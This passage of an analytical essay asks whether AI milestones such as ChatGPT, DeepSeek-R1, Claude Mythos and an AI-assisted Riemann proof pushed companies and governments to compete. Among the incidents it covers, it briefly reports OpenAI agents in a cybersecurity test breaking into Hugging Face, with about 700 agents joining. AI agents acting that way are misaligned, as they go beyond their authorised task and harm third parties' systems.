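| 30 October | US | Executive order on AI | Mostly regulating |

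Britain came closest to being provoked. The government said the taskforce would help secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many uses, and gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples. But by the summer the taskforce was focused on safety research, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. It never built a British competitor to ChatGPT. The supercomputer money followed an independent review of Britain's computing needs, which the government had started in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

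China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group after its Standing Committee, mentioned general AI in the official summary of a meeting about the economy. It called for attention to developing the technology, building an environment for innovation and preventing risks. The summary was a sign of what the leadership was thinking about, but it included no funding commitment, and the Chinese term it used can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. Beijing's city government took a more practical step in May, when it promised to help developers of large models get computing power and data.

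The Chinese internet regulator's July rules required chatbots to respect "core socialist values" but dropped several tough provisions from an earlier draft. Paul Triolo, by then at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that the mixed message showed the government had not made up its mind.

As with GPT-3, the United States had no foreign leader to catch up with. The new research institutes extended a programme that dated from 2020. In January 2023 a federal task force had also asked for $2.6 billion over six years to give academics computing power and data. Congress did not fund the plan that year, even though it was complete and AI was getting wide public attention.

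By the standard used for GPT-3, ChatGPT provoked companies much more clearly than it did governments. It made officials far more interested in AI, but many of them focused on what companies should be allowed to do.

### Is urgency just information about the stakes?

Google learned from ChatGPT that tens of millions of people would use a chatbot that often got its facts wrong. If Google hurried for that reason, the distinction between informational and motivational effects is hard to draw, because motivation may simply be information about how much a technology is worth.

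In the p × V > C model, beliefs about feasibility (p) and beliefs about the prize (V) depend on different evidence. Benchmarks can show that a model answers questions well without showing that anyone wants to talk to it. Huang made this point when he said that InstructGPT-type models looked unimpressive on academic tests, and might even be a step backwards, but that the data from real users was amazing.

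Suppose Google already puts p at 0.9, the cost of acting at 10, and the value of a chatbot at 20 if the public wants one and zero if it doesn't. If Google sees a 30 per cent chance of demand, V is 6 and pV is 5.4, so it waits. If ChatGPT raises that chance to 90 per cent, V becomes 18 and pV becomes 16.2, so Google acts. Here the objection is correct, because only Google's belief about demand has changed.

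A competitor's product can also change the stakes. Suppose Google already knows that a chatbot would earn it 20 but take 15 away from search advertising. V is then 5 and pV is 4.5, so Google does not launch its chatbot. Microsoft, which had invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, then puts OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. If Google will now lose the 15 whether or not it launches a chatbot, that loss no longer counts against launching, so V rises to 20 and pV to 18. Google launches its chatbot even though it has learned nothing new about what chatbots can do or how many people want them.

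Pride and embarrassment could also make managers hurry, even when neither their beliefs nor the stakes have changed. This is hard to detect at Google because it also had good commercial reasons to act. Pichai's admission that "you always wish you had done it" is fairly weak evidence of such a reaction.

The motivational effect is therefore a change in urgency that can have several causes, often including information about the stakes. The distinction is still useful because someone could have understood the GPT-3 paper perfectly without knowing how many people would want a chatbot, or when Microsoft would use one against Google.

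It works less well for governments. Most ministers had not read the GPT-3 paper, and ChatGPT let them see in a few minutes what a language model could do. ChatGPT probably raised their estimates of both p and V, but we cannot separate the two effects using the public record.

### Which explanation gains?

Disbelief in scaling, the first view, is a poor explanation for Google's behaviour just before ChatGPT, because the company had already trained PaLM and plainly thought large models were worth building. Google may still have doubted that the public would accept an unreliable chatbot, and Pichai's comments support this, but a doubt about demand fits better with the second view, that rivals saw no reason to hurry. Disbelief remains a plausible explanation for investors and politicians, who could try the technology for themselves once ChatGPT was released.

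This evidence best supports the second view. Google had studied language models for years but declared an emergency only when one threatened the business that funded the rest of the company. The roles reversed in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Gemini had strong test results by then, but it also had 650 million monthly users, so OpenAI risked losing customers.

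Google and Baidu could respond to ChatGPT quickly in large part because they already had language models. Google had LaMDA, and Baidu had the large ERNIE model it announced in 2021. Neither could have built a large language model and a chatbot from nothing in about three months. This supports the third view, that rivals had been responding out of sight. It also means that the burst of launches in early 2023 makes the reaction to ChatGPT look larger than it was, because much of the work came earlier.

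Google's reaction is a less clear test of the fourth view, which stresses publicity. ChatGPT's audience was largely people who might otherwise have used Google, so the publicity and the commercial threat were almost the same thing. Governments are a better test, but the results are mixed. Mass use got their attention, but it led more often to rules than to rival models, and in Congress even a finished spending plan was not enough. Publicity may explain why a government acts, but not whether it chooses to compete.

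### How close is the comparison?

Much else changed in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The models improved, and better chips and training methods made them cheaper to build, so a rival that responded in 2023 faced a lower C than it would have in 2020. The worst of the pandemic had passed. Investors were already excited about AI that generates text and images. When Wang Yonggang, of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, visited Silicon Valley in November 2022, he found almost everyone talking about it.

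OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Google's code red and the announcement of Bard came before that, so they are good evidence of ChatGPT's effect. The Google merger, the funding for the British taskforce and the Politburo statement came afterwards, and may have been responses to GPT-4, the better model, as much as to ChatGPT.

InstructGPT is a closer match to ChatGPT than GPT-3 is. It came out only ten months before ChatGPT, used nearly the same training method and scored about as well on standard tests, yet Google is not known to have declared an emergency over it. The comparison is imperfect because extra training on conversations made ChatGPT noticeably better to talk to, which for most users was a real improvement in the technology.

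## Does a foreign rival or a security threat make the difference? DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos

ChatGPT provoked companies that had something to lose. Governments may need a different reason to hurry, such as a foreign competitor or a threat to national security. AlexNet, GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave the US government neither reason. All three were foreign to China, but none was obviously dangerous.

Unlike the earlier milestones, two later models presented governments with a foreign rival or a security threat. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which confronted Washington with a foreign rival. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. This made it a security problem for both the American and Chinese governments, and for Beijing it was also a foreign model.

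### DeepSeek-R1 and Washington

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had first released four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's parameters for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Specialists already knew from o1 that reasoning models worked, but they learned from R1 that one could be cheap and that a Chinese company could build it.

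Investors took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month before, but its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store only that weekend. As with GPT-3 in July 2020, people outside the field paid attention once they could see the model working.

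The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Sinica's *The DeepSeek Moment* (2025), a talk at Carnegie Mellon University that April, describes astonishment and disbelief across broad parts of American society. By then a trade war had also turned attention towards China, so R1 was not the only cause of this reaction.

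The comparison with Sputnik is loose because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, while R1 only caught up with an American model. OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger one, o3, in December 2024. Learning that their lead was smaller than they had thought was less humiliating for Americans than losing it would have been.

Stargate, the biggest announcement that looks like a response to R1, was not a response to it. The plan, by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others, to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres over four years became public at the White House on 21 January, the day after R1's release, but builders had been at work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. On 23 January Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan, but he had promised during his campaign to replace his predecessor's AI policy, and the order came before the market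 fell.

The official steps that did name DeepSeek were mostly defensive. In February members of Congress introduced a bill to keep its app off government devices. In April a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party called for tighter chip controls in a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. That same week Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the US government agreed to let those sales resume, which suggests that officials did not think they faced an emergency.

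OpenAI gave a clearer sign of hurrying. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised to move up some of the company's releases. The promise was clearly linked to DeepSeek, but it is unclear what OpenAI gave up to make the change.

### The contrast with 1957

In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that the United States had met DeepSeek with "anxiety and retreat". After Sputnik, he recalled, the country increased spending, redesigned school courses and attracted foreign scientists. After R1, Trump proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, by nearly 40 per cent and the National Science Foundation by 56 per cent. Foreign scientists were leaving or staying away, and tariffs were at their highest since the Great Depression.

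Congress mostly refused the cuts, so Tabarrok was describing a retreat that the White House wanted but did not get. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before, and slightly increased the budget of the National Institutes of Health. But it approved nothing like the increase that followed Sputnik, which in proportion would have raised the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to about $24 billion.

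There is also little reason to think DeepSeek caused the proposed cuts, which were part of a broader campaign against federal spending and universities. The contrast with 1957 is good evidence for the narrower claim that a Chinese success in AI was not enough to make the White House protect science budgets.

One reply to Tabarrok is that private companies were doing the work. Tabarrok partly conceded this, noting that big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. A state that wanted to answer Sputnik had to pay for rockets itself, but in 2025 several American companies were already building better models than R1 at their own expense, so Washington had a good reason not to build one. It is harder to call the companies' spending a response to R1. Before R1 came out, Microsoft had already announced plans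 to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year, and investors' first reaction to R1 was to wonder whether such spending was necessary.

The other reply is based on later federal programmes. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), Republicans at the hearing repeatedly presented the programme as a way to stay ahead of China. Democrats answered that the administration was helping China by damaging American research, and questioned its plans for further NSF cuts.

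The Genesis Mission is the best candidate for a competitive response by the US government. It has a date and a substantial budget, although agencies can "commit" money they already had. But it lacks a link to R1. It began ten months after R1's release, and the speakers at the hearing talked about Chinese spending, universities and supply chains. DeepSeek probably strengthened a general case for competing with China that many officials already accepted.

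### Washington and Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so they could fix their own systems. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said that some of the model's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. This was valuable news for rivals because it implied that anyone who built a good enough general model might get the same skills.

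On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, which made the meeting easy to arrange. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). The timing suggests that officials had heard about Mythos before the announcement, so the publicity that followed can't explain their first response.

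Ten days later Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the White House, although the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). By mid-May the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying, was testing it. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) adds that the White House had spent a month arguing about how to regulate the release of models like it, after denouncing such regulation for more than a year.

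The journalist Sebastian Mallaby called the change a "180". In CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*, he said that as late as March the administration would have thought it crazy to suppress an American model for safety. Hassett's account also supports a link to Mythos. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he called Mythos "the first of them" and said officials were working almost full time on a system for vetting new models.

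Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source who said that part of that system, a framework for testing AI used by government, had been in the works before Mythos "sparked a new cybersecurity panic". As with AlphaGo in China, the event helped people who had already started drafting.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from industry leaders and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement of Mythos. The May draft would have let the government examine the most capable models for up to 90 days before their developers gave them to other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14 days,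 according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) made the arrangement voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. It told agencies to strengthen their defences and set up a clearing house for software flaws. Officials were to look for funding in existing grant programmes. The text mentions neither Mythos nor China, but the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, thinks the release of Mythos partly motivated it.

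A much harsher step followed within two weeks. On 12 June Anthropic revealed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop offering Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to anyone outside the United States and to foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Paul Triolo told Gordon (2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*) that no government had before ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

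Washington therefore reacted faster and more forcefully to Mythos than to GPT-3, ChatGPT or R1. By the standard used for those models, though, Mythos did not provoke the US government. Officials regulated an American company and restricted foreigners' access to its product. The threat made them act urgently on control and defence, neither of which required catching up with anyone. Nobody proposed a federal model to match Mythos, and there was no reason to, since an American company had built it and the NSA could use it.

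The ban may have provoked other countries more than the model did. Institutions in about 15 countries had received access through Glasswing and then lost it. Gordon quotes Sung Kim, the founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage, calling AI a "strategic national asset" and urging the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Kim sells Korean models, and South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop them, so his comments suggest that the ban strengthened the case for self-reliance more than that it led to a new programme.

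### Did it take an incident?

Washington reacted to Mythos in 2026 before the model was known to have caused any serious damage, which counts against the idea that governments discount laboratories' warnings and act only when something goes wrong. The best-known accident came in July, after both the executive order and the Commerce Department's ban. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the company behind BLOOM and a large platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

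An earlier attack is an even better comparison. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude, the company's main family of models, to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. If Mallaby is right about the mood in March 2026, this real attack had not changed the White House's general attitude to regulation four months later. A demonstration of what a model could do then changed that attitude within weeks.

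Incidents may still have mattered. The November campaign could have contributed to the testing framework that predated Mythos, and officials who had seen one model help spies would more easily believe a warning about a stronger one. The effects of the Hugging Face break-in are also hard to trace. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. The investigation is an attempt to hold companies responsible, so it would not count as competing even if the break-in had directly caused it.

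Officials may have reacted differently to Mythos because it suggested that many more attacks were coming, from whoever built the next such model, and that there was a short time to prepare. The espionage campaign and the break-in were already over when the public heard about them, and somebody could be blamed.

### Beijing and Claude Mythos

China is the harder test of whether a foreign rival and a security threat make a government compete, because Mythos presented Beijing with both. Anthropic also did not offer its models in China.

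In April the reaction came mostly from commentators, few of whom loudly doubted Anthropic. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of the decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication Founder Park worried that if companies stopped selling their best models openly, followers could no longer use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and would struggle even to find out how the leading models worked. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China made the most nationalistic argument, that Glasswing's members could quickly fix flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also used, while Chinese security companies had to find those flaws by themselves. ChinaTalk translated all three pieces.

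Mythos, like GPT-3, alarmed people in China partly because they could not get access to it. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Mythos "could be a second wake-up call after ChatGPT", but index.vn's *Anthropic's Mythos AI disrupts central banks and governments worldwide* found little public response from China.

By June, Chinese executives were openly calling for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, compared the model to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China had to develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Tang Jie, the Wu Dao researcher whose start-up is now called Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, though he and Zhou both had products to sell.

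Chinese officials were more interested in control. In May Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). No official is known to have linked the travel rule to Mythos. Over the following weeks the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington take control of tools like Mythos and wanted to be able to do the same.

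If so, it was in no hurry to use that power. In July the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone could download, apparently without close state scrutiny. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in the same way in June. At the time, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Washington was still arguing over how to let Anthropic release its own models. In a speech that month President Xi Jinping praised openness but also said AI must always remain under human control, which left officials free to allow or restrict open releases.

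The clearest evidence of official alarm came in August, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it for ordinary purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that the officials had no immediate plans to act against American AI companies but were drafting sanctions in case Washington moved first. Xi was due to visit the United States on 24 September, and Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that sanctions would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

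At the end of the month, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster attacked Anthropic and set conditions for talks on AI. It insisted that American companies must face the same safety and audit rules as Chinese ones (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). The response looks more like bargaining than an attempt to catch up.

Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 7 August that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, which might make it about the size of Mythos. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) describes the project as an attempt to rival Mythos and says DeepSeek was working on a competitor to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither report gives a starting date, so ByteDance may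 have begun before April, and an AI company would want a bigger model even without Mythos. Mythos may have made the project larger or more urgent, but nobody at ByteDance has publicly said so.

In October the commerce ministry published a draft list of export controls on AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that companies have already made public, AsiaOne reported. The July preparations have therefore led to a formal proposal, but not yet to a rule with a final list.

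On the public record, the Chinese government imposed limited restrictions, prepared further ones and left it to companies to speed up AI development. It is not known to have created a programme or budget to match Mythos. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as focused on state control and on spreading AI through the domestic economy, while Americans concentrate on building the most advanced models. One reason for the limited response may be that, given these priorities, the Chinese government has less to gain from owning the best model than American developers assume.

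A secret Chinese programme would change this judgement. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says that the country's nuclear and satellite work was highly classified in its early years, and that nobody outside China has a confident estimate of how much compute it has. The newsletter's writers disagreed about how Beijing would treat the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Irene Zhang gave a 45 per cent chance that the state would keep it to itself, while Jordan Schneider gave 15 per cent and expected a staged release similar to Glasswing.

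### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

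Rivals can learn a great deal from the proof about what AI can do. Many people had doubted that AI could solve a problem of this kind so soon, and a result that a computer has checked line by line is hard to dismiss. But a theorem about primes poses no military threat and takes no customers from other firms. If governments act only when they see a security threat, we would expect them not to react to the proof.

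So far the proof looks like a milestone that failed to provoke a response, and no government programme appears to cite it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, treated it as a story about mathematics. In its article *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak worried that companies might end up deciding "what are theorems" because only they had the machines. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist at Tsinghua University, went further in an interview with Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by China's science ministry. He complained that a few American companies controlled the best computing power for research and restricted Chinese scholars' access to some of it. He thought correcting this required national action and sustained spending on basic science, but he also saw a chance for Chinese mathematics to catch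 up.

Yau has asked for money and can point to a famous event, so he may be what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur. But the latest available reports come barely two weeks after the proof, which is far too soon to score any government's response.

Rival laboratories work faster, and mathematics may already be a race among them. OpenAI had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September through a targeted effort. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Laboratories evidently think that solving such problems brings prestige or demonstrates research ability, even if ministries don't.

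The US government did react to AI mathematics once it affected encryption. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems. *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the agencies attributed the discoveries to AI models that had solved open mathematical problems. The agencies did not name the problems, so there is no basis for connecting the announcement to the Riemann proof.

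The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, although the joint statement described no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The companies had privately warned officials beforehand, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The agency had wanted this change for years because of quantum computing, so the AI discoveries again sped up an existing plan. Four days later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's behind-the-scenes efforts to a secret regulatory regime.
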